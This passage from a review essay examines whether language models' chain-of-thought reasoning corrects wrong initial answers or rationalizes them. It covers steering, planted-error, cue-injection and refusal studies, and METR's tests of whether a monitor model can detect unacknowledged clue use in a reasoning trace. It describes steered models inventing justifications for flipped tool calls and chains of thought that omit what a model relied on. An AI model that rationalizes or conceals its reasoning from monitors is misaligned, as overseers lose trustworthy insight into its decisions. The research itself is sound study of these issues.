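Comparing Qwen's two modes comes close to testing it with reasoning free and blocked. Qwen flipped more often when it could reason, although reasoning should have prevented some flips if it checked the decision. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept the vector on while the model reasoned, so more reasoning gave the vector more tokens to act on, and each distorted sentence could influence the next. The result shows that reasoning did not protect the decision from continuous interference, but it leaves open whether reasoning would have corrected a wrong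 start without that interference.

The researchers also counted any change from the model's usual decision as a flip, even if that decision was wrong, so some flips may have corrected mistakes.

### How often the text rationalized the flip

Reasoning was generally longer when the decision flipped. When the researchers steered Qwen toward making a tool call on When2Call, its reasoning in flipped cases grew from 420 to 735 tokens on average. The increases ranged from 5% to 102% across the two models, problem sets and directions.

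Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare each steered response with the ordinary one and sort the difference into one of six categories. They report the cases where the two models agreed. Two categories are clear forms of rationalization: inventing facts or details to support the decision, and noticing a problem with the decision but dismissing that problem on weak grounds.

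When steering induced a call, these categories covered 156 of the 161 flipped cases. In one example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool was for volume, then that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

When steering suppressed a call, 4 of the 88 flipped cases fell into those two categories. In 61, the model hedged more or wavered between decisions, and in the other 23 it argued fluently for the new decision without visible conflict. Even if we count those 23 as rationalization, the total is 27, under a third of the cases. The paper's claim that models often rationalize a flip therefore depends mainly on the other direction of steering.

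The difference may come from the task. To call an unsuitable tool, a model has to supply some input, which it almost has to make up, whereas declining a call only requires some reason for doubt. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally made the call, but under steering it generated reasoning about whether the city name needed a state and ended with a request for more information. This reasoning could be a justification for a decision already made, or the vector could have lowered the model's confidence in details that it would normally accept.

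### Decisions that did not flip

Cox and colleagues classified only runs where the wrong first answer changed the model's final answer. If reasoning can correct a wrong start, the corrections should be among the other runs, so the study's results would not include them.

Esakkiraja and colleagues include the cases where steering did not change the model's final decision. The two judges agreed on 353 of them. In 239, or about two-thirds, they saw no meaningful difference from the ordinary response. The simplest explanation is that steering was too weak to change the model's initial decision in those cases, so there was nothing to correct. In another 104, the model hedged or reconsidered more than usual before making its original decision, so these are the best candidates for cases where the reasoning successfully checked the first answer.

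In one example, the user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. Steering the model away from a tool call made its reasoning about 3.6 times as long. The reasoning included uncertainty about whether the tool accepted states and the option of asking for a city, then cited an example in the tool's description suggesting that it accepted wider regions. The model made the same call as it had without steering. The reasoning seems to have resolved the uncertainty, but the steering vector had probably caused it, and the model might have made the call anyway.

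Some cases may also have resisted steering because their questions were easier. In all eight combinations of model, problem set and steering direction, the cases that resisted had shorter reasoning before any steering. On When2Call, for example, Qwen's unsteered reasoning averaged 208 tokens in cases that resisted suppression and 537 in those that flipped. If models write more when a decision is close, the vector mostly flipped decisions that were easy to change.

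Cox and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering flipped only a few more answers than random vectors did. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, which would help verification. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because its architecture activates only some of its parts for each token, which they say requires a different technique. So few flips could therefore mean that the steering did not work.

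### Handing over a wrong partial solution

Experimenters can avoid this interference by putting the error in the text. The error stays in view, but the model is free to reject it. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* by Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), one model continues from another's unsuccessful reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question.
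2. The researchers cut it after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its tokens and force an answer.
3. If that answer is wrong, they give the partial text to a second, usually stronger model.
4. The second model either answers immediately or continues the reasoning before it answers.

The researchers used five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The ranges below cover different pairs of models:

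| Second model's answer | After 20%, immediate | After 20%, continued | After 80%, immediate | After 80%, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, right | 21–34% | 43–68% | 16–25% | 26–50% |
| GPQA Diamond, same wrong answer | 28–51% | 15–33% | 50–66% | 30–57% |
| MMLU-Pro, right | 14–30% | 46–69% | 9–24% | 21–45% |
| MMLU-Pro, same wrong answer | 28–42% | 14–24% | 57–75% | 40–60% |

Averaged over the four cuts, the second model's accuracy was 16 to 43 percentage points higher when it could continue reasoning than when it had to answer immediately, depending on the pair and the questions. If the reasoning served only to justify an answer, accuracy would not have improved, so at least some of it served another purpose. An experimenter who looked only at immediate answers would have concluded that the models were stuck with the error.

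Some of the improvement may not be correction, though. After 20% of the reasoning, the first model may not have reached an answer. Its forced answer may have been a guess, which would leave the second model to finish an unsolved problem. The results after 80% are more relevant because the text is more likely to contain a developed argument for the wrong answer. Continued reasoning still helped at that point, but the second model repeated the wrong answer in 30% to 60% of cases. The questions that the first model still had wrong after 80% were also probably harder, which would reduce corrections however well the second model checked.

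Ballon and colleagues did not give the second model partial texts that led to right answers, so they can't say how often it would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. They did compare each model's answers without reasoning to its answers with its own full reasoning. With reasoning, the answer changed from right to wrong in 7% to 11% of cases on GPQA Diamond and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro, while overall accuracy rose by 18 to 33 points. Reasoning corrected far more answers than it made wrong, but these were the models' ordinary answers rather than planted ones.

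### Planting a wrong step or a wrong conclusion

Giving text to a different model doesn't show whether a model will check its own work. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, put errors into a model's own chain of thought. They tested nine reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved. They interrupted the reasoning at five points, added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or some other disturbance, and let the model continue eight times from each point.

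Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly all problems. Errors near the beginning did more harm, and larger models recovered more often. Recovering from some disturbances more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

This is encouraging for verification, but some of the planted errors may not have been errors. One problem is to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. In the paper's example of a wrong step, the new number is 500 plus the original, and is also 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are correct. If the language model asked to write wrong steps often wrote correct ones, the recovery rate overstates how well the tested models caught mistakes.

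Von Recum and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content. This removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", and made the models less accurate. The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery. However, the paraphrase changed the style of the whole text, so the loss of these expressions may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

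Planting a wrong final answer is closer to giving the model a wrong first answer than planting an error in one step is. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the last sentence of correct working with a wrong answer. In 500 trials, one model gave the planted answer 63% of the time and the right one 28% of the time. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave the planted answer in 47% of 200 trials and was never right, though it was right 33% of the time when the last sentence was correct. The models could have caught the error by comparing the last sentence with the working, but they usually did not. Because the wrong answer came at the end of a finished solution, the experiment is more like Ballon and colleagues' immediate answers than their continued ones.

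Cue-injection tests put the wrong answer in the question instead, such as "I got 15 for this, but please check." The cue stays in the prompt while the model reasons, and a model that follows it may be deferring to someone who seems to know better rather than defending its own answer. The type of question also matters, because a model can recompute a sum but may have no way to check a half-remembered fact. In Macar and colleagues' tests, hints from a professor left the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, but without a version that blocks reasoning, we can't tell whether the reasoning led the model to reject them.

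### Mistakes the model makes itself

Models give wrong first answers to some questions without any intervention. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six. Nine of the 10 correct answers came from the half of the runs with reasoning, so reasoning helped only slightly.

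In these runs, the model may have been checking the answer too narrowly rather than justifying it. In an example that Jo describes, the model weighed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly considered whether the car was already near the car wash, but did not pursue the point. A model that overlooks the same fact when it answers and when it checks can keep the wrong answer even if the check is genuine.

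Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", the oracle's output was "walk" just before the model gave its recommendation. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late. This is hard to accept because any override should have happened by that point. The oracle may have been detecting something other than the model's upcoming answer.

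*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern in models attempting interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. It traced each failure to a wrong belief, usually formed in the first few steps. The models expressed doubt about that belief at least once in 89.4% of the failed attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%, so expressing doubt is evidently not enough to correct a mistake. The 7.5% probably understates how well the models correct themselves, because it leaves out attempts that succeeded after a correction.

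*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer. Hard questions make both errors more likely, so the association does not show how much the first step itself constrains the later reasoning.

### A cleaner experiment

An experiment could combine the strengths of these designs:

1. Choose questions that the model can usually answer with reasoning but often gets wrong without it.
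2. Start some runs with one of the model's own wrong first answers, and others with a right one.
3. In half of each group, let the model reason freely. In the other half, block the reasoning and ask for a final answer. Do not steer the model at any point.
4. Count the wrong answers that become right, those that become a different wrong answer, and the right answers that become wrong.

Suppose the model corrects 60 of 100 wrong first answers when it reasons and 15 when it does not, and changes 3 of 100 right first answers to wrong ones with reasoning and 2 without. Reasoning would then account for 45 extra corrections and one extra error, which would not happen if it only justified the first answer. The model might still have solved the problem again instead of examining its first answer. To find out, the experimenter could include runs with no first answer and see whether the model reasons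 differently or is right more often.

The existing studies each have some of these features:

| Study | Source of the wrong start | Steering during the reasoning | Reasoning free and blocked | Changes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Steering | Yes | No | Right to wrong |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Steering | Yes | For Qwen3-4B only | Any change of decision |
| Ballon and colleagues | Another model's reasoning | No | Yes | Wrong to right; right to wrong only without planting |
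| Von Recum and colleagues | An altered step | No | Free only | Recoveries, with harmless edits for comparison |
| Jo | The model's own mistake | No | Yes | Wrong and right final answers |

Ballon and colleagues come closest, and would come closer if they also gave the model partial texts that led to right answers. The steering studies would need to switch off the vector before the reasoning starts, and force an immediate answer in some runs to confirm that the model had a wrong first answer to correct.

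## Models with less or more reasoning, compared with people

Researchers can run a model on the same questions with its reasoning turned off, turned on, or given a larger budget (a higher limit on the tokens it may write before answering), instead of cutting or editing a particular chain of thought. These comparisons measure how much the reasoning improves answers on average, but not what it did in any single run.

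The average difference measures only the net effect of reasoning. If reasoning corrected as many answers as it made wrong, the difference would be zero, even if many answers had changed.

Comparing two runs on a single question is also unreliable, because the model's answer can change by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without changing anything. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If only the second run had included reasoning, someone looking at one of those 16 questions might have concluded that the reasoning corrected the answer.

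### Reflection problems without reasoning

For an early comparison, the preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, which they later extended to GPT-4, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new problems of three types. The first type is modeled on the bat-and-ball problem. In an example of the second, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the solver must work out how long 4 people take to tailor 4 (7 hours, not 4). In the third, something doubles daily, and the solver must work out when it reached half its final size.

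Researchers gave the same problems to OpenAI's models and to 455 people. They then told an older model to use algebra, which made it write out its reasoning, and told newer models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
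| GPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4, told to answer at once | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Accuracy alone understates how much the reasoning changed GPT-3's answers. The share of tempting answers fell by 51 points, but the share of other mistakes rose by more than half that amount. GPT-4 hardly needed to write anything, and most of its mistakes without reasoning were tempting answers. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy also did not change significantly from about 59% when the instruction stopped it from writing out its reasoning.

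Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the newer models had well-developed intuitions. The researchers also improved GPT-3's immediate answers by putting solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92% with two examples of the tailoring type, from 12% to 92% with seven of the doubling type, and from 0% to about 78% with 30 of the bat-and-ball type.

These gains don't show that GPT-3 understood the problems any better. It could solve the tailoring problems by repeating the time given in the question, and the doubling problems by subtracting one from the total. The people Franiatte and colleagues trained could have used a similar shortcut, halving the number that came to mind.

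### Larger budgets and cognitive biases

If deliberation corrects hasty judgments, more of it should weaken the biases that psychologists attribute to haste. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction with 30 managerial decisions, five for each of six biases. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. In framing, people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. Every decision had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the models answered by choosing a point on a scale. The bias score is

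s = k(μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ (n − 1)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average choices in the biasing and neutral versions, n is the number of points on the scale, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families, pairing reasoning models with similar models that do not reason. For OpenAI, the comparison was the same model with reasoning turned off. Each model answered each version ten times at each setting, for 12,350 responses in total. The reasoning models had token limits of up to 8,192, but these limits had little effect on how many reasoning tokens most of them wrote on average:

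| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The last two models kept reasoning even when the limit was zero, so Kraishan excluded those responses. For GPT-5.1, an eightfold increase in the limit produced two more tokens. A researcher who recorded only the limits would have wrongly reported testing much longer reasoning.

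Kraishan found no sign that reasoning reduced bias. When direction is ignored, the reasoning models' scores averaged 0.031 higher than their counterparts', a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157). Bias also didn't reliably shrink when a model wrote more. Of the six biases, only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in people, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The score for framing was −0.336, so the models shifted the opposite way from people.

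The test of longer reasoning is weak, though, because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote nearly the same amount at every limit that Kraishan analyzed. The comparison of no reasoning with some reasoning is better, especially for GPT-5.1, but that model wrote only about 120 tokens. So the results show that a modest amount of reasoning did not remove these biases, but they don't show what effect several thousand extra tokens would have had.

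The score may also count some defensible choices as biases. The average score for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was −0.586, a reversal of the usual bias. Kraishan notes that someone who always chose the option with the best average payoff would produce the same reversal, and good reasoning should not change such choices. However, results varied widely across the five loss-aversion decisions.

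Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt seemed to work slightly better than longer reasoning. It lowered anchoring on all five decisions, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect. With only five decisions, this could be chance (p = 0.057).

### Reasoning about harmful requests

Developers also hope that reasoning will help models decide which requests to refuse. A model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, and refusing more often makes the first error less common but the second more common. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses with reasoning and 32 without, then recorded whether most of the responses in each set were refusals.

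The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. When decisions changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often when they reasoned, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more often. Reasoning changed how willing the models were to comply but did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

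The unchanged decisions here are stronger evidence against effective checking than those on GPT-4's reflection problems, because there were many more errors to correct. The researchers had chosen hard prompts, and even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful ones and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. The models may still have checked their decisions but missed what made a request harmful, much as Qwen3-8B missed the car in Jo's car-wash question.

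Ri and colleagues go further and describe the reasoning as largely post-hoc rationalization. A linear probe could predict the final decision from the activations at the first reasoning token, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut chains of thought at five points and sampled eight final responses after each cut. If q is the share of those responses that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

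4q(1 − q)

This is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they are evenly split. Its average over prompts was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning.

That result shows only that responses to the same partial text agree with each other. They may still differ from the response after the full text. If a model answered directly from the partial text, it could refuse eight times after a fifth of its reasoning and comply eight times at the end, and the measure would be zero at both points. The comparison with no reasoning is more informative because it shows that most decisions stayed the same.

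The researchers also looked for places where the text switched between favoring refusal and favoring compliance. Only 15% to 34% of chains of thought contained such a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the response in the direction the text suggested. So the models only occasionally acted on their written deliberation.

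Text that someone else adds to the reasoning can have a much larger effect. When the researchers inserted safety reminders while Olmo reasoned, its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 32.5%. Its refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 21.2% to 44.9%, so the reminders mostly made it more cautious. They could clearly change Olmo's early decisions, though its own reasoning seldom did.

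### When the model needs its reasoning

The models in these comparisons could often answer without reasoning, so the reasoning had little to add. METR compared such cases with ones where a model needed its reasoning. It started from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers give a model a question that is too hard for it, along with a clue that reveals the answer. If the model answers correctly, it has presumably used the clue, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions doing so.

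Anthropic's questions were multiple choice, so a model could also be right by luck. METR replaced them with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others gave a calculation or a riddle. To measure difficulty, METR had the model answer each clue immediately, many times with different numbers. If the model was right at most 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring reasoning.

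METR judged the chains of thought by two standards. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed standard requires the text to show each major step from the clue to the answer. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23, its chain of thought is faithful under the relaxed standard but not the strict one.

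The three models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B) were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult clues, but almost always faithful by the relaxed standard when they needed their reasoning. Among 21,272 such responses, METR found three that plausibly, but not certainly, neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is what the bottleneck argument in nostalgebraist's essay predicts for difficult clues. With easy ones, the model can leave the steps out, but its chain of thought can still reveal that it used a clue. METR had o3, an OpenAI model, read the mathematics problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and judge whether the model being tested had used one. It detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue, and about 99% even for clues that needed no reasoning. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of responses where there was no clue. A solution that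 gives an answer without working it out looks suspicious, even if it doesn't mention the answer's source.

The setup probably made the models more likely to disclose that they used the clues. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that labeled the mathematics problem unsolvable and the clue solvable. A model that uses the clue is then following its instructions and has little reason to hide that use. METR describes clue use as a strained stand-in for the dangerous behavior that developers want to detect.

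The study also averages over runs. Blocking the reasoning shows that a model usually can't solve a certain kind of clue without it. Whether the model used its reasoning in a particular run has to be inferred from that average. Because the model had few other ways to get the answer, inferring that it did is much safer than inferring from an unchanged answer that a model didn't use its reasoning.

### Time spent on right and wrong answers

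Researchers can also compare how much people and models reason when the amount isn't controlled. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed their data to see whether successful attempts at a problem take more or less time than failed attempts at the same problem.

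Controlling for the problem matters because hard problems both take longer and cause more failures. Wang's statistical model gives each problem its own baseline, then estimates how much longer or shorter an attempt tends to be when it succeeds. Time is measured in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for six open models. These are the estimates, converted to percentages:

| Task | Successful attempts by people | Successful attempts by models |
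|---|---|---|
| H-ARC (visual puzzles) | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| INTUIT (physical and social intuition) | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Cortes (relations between items), analyzed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Cortes, analyzed together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

On H-ARC, where people redraw a pattern on a grid, some failures came from people who stopped after a few moves. Accounting for the number of moves removed about half of the difference in time. The models tended to keep going when they were failing. Compared with successful attempts of similar length, their failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt on H-ARC and more repetition on Cortes.

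The difference in sign is clearest on H-ARC. On INTUIT, the estimate for people could be due to chance (p = 0.087), although the difference between people and models was reliable. On Cortes, the sign for models depends on how the data are analyzed, and each model made only five to eight errors.

These figures also do not describe how an individual person or model behaves. The data contain one attempt per problem from each model, so the estimates for models compare different models on the same problem. The human data do not identify participants, so the result may come as much from people who tried hard throughout as from people who adjusted their effort to the problem.

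Even so, long reasoning is poor evidence that a model is getting closer to an answer. Wang suggests that an agent should continue only while another step is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the resources it uses. People may judge when to stop differently from models, or they may value their time more. To measure how much extra tokens help, Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to the same model and problem, running each many times, and comparing how often the answers are right. Kraishan's results show why such an experiment would also have to confirm that the budgets changed how much the model wrote.

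### How far the comparison with people carries

People and models are similar in some ways. People in the two-response experiments usually kept their first answer, and the models that Ri and colleagues tested usually made the same decision with and without reasoning. Practice can also make deliberation less necessary for both. Training made people's first answers right more often, and solved examples in the prompt did the same for GPT-3, although they did not permanently change the model.

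These similarities support the idea that an unchanged answer is weak evidence of whether a check took place, but they do not show that models and people use the same process. Hagendorff and colleagues use words such as "intuition" for models but say they do not mean to equate the two.

A person who first thinks of 10 cents has that answer in mind while deliberating, and it may influence what they think next. A model's forced answer in a truncation test can't influence the original chain of thought, because the experimenter asks for it on a separate copy of the text. The model might never have produced that answer if nobody had asked. A match between a model's forced and final answers is therefore weaker evidence of an early belief than a match between a person's first and final answers.

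The length of reasoning is also harder to interpret in models than in people. A person who thinks for longer gives up time and usually has a reason to. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding text that ends in the right answer, and if that training also favors longer text, a model may keep writing after it has nothing left to work out. Wang raises this possibility, citing Hu, who asked whether reasoning traces are "performative scaffolding".

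People also report how sure they feel, and psychologists use this feeling of rightness to explain why people accept one answer and reconsider another. Some measures of models' internal states or outputs behave a little like this feeling. For instance, the confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues found affects how often a model writes "wait". But nobody has established that this direction has the same function as the human feeling, and a model's ability to rate its confidence does not show that it feels anything.

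Kambhampati, who compared chains of thought to mumbling, thinks that even calling them "thinking" is harmful. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that the term is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and leads researchers into unproductive work. They point out that the usual training rewards a correct final answer regardless of the text before it. They also note that DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to stop it from mixing English and Chinese, so part of the text's resemblance to human thought comes from efforts to make it readable.

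The best-known target of Kambhampati and colleagues' criticism is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1. People say "aha" to signal that something has changed in their mind. The researchers argue that a model has no such internal state, and that writing "aha" only adds one token to its text.

This is a good argument against taking the word at face value, but it goes too far, because some computation produces the word and that computation could already reflect a discovery. Whether it does is an empirical question. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations followed sharp changes in a probe's confidence for one model on one set of questions, but not consistently elsewhere. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to what the text tells a human reader. They do not object to research on how the text helps the model, so a model could depend heavily on its chain of thought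 without contradicting their position.

Part of this disagreement is about what reasoning is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that researchers often leave their assumptions about such concepts unstated, and that these assumptions determine which evidence counts and how to interpret it. Someone who thinks reasoning requires each step to follow logically from the last will want to check the steps. If reasoning is whatever reliably corrects mistakes, the experiments with wrong first answers matter more, even when the text is untidy. If reasoning requires conscious deliberation, ablation can't settle whether a model reasons, though it can still show whether the answer depends on the text.
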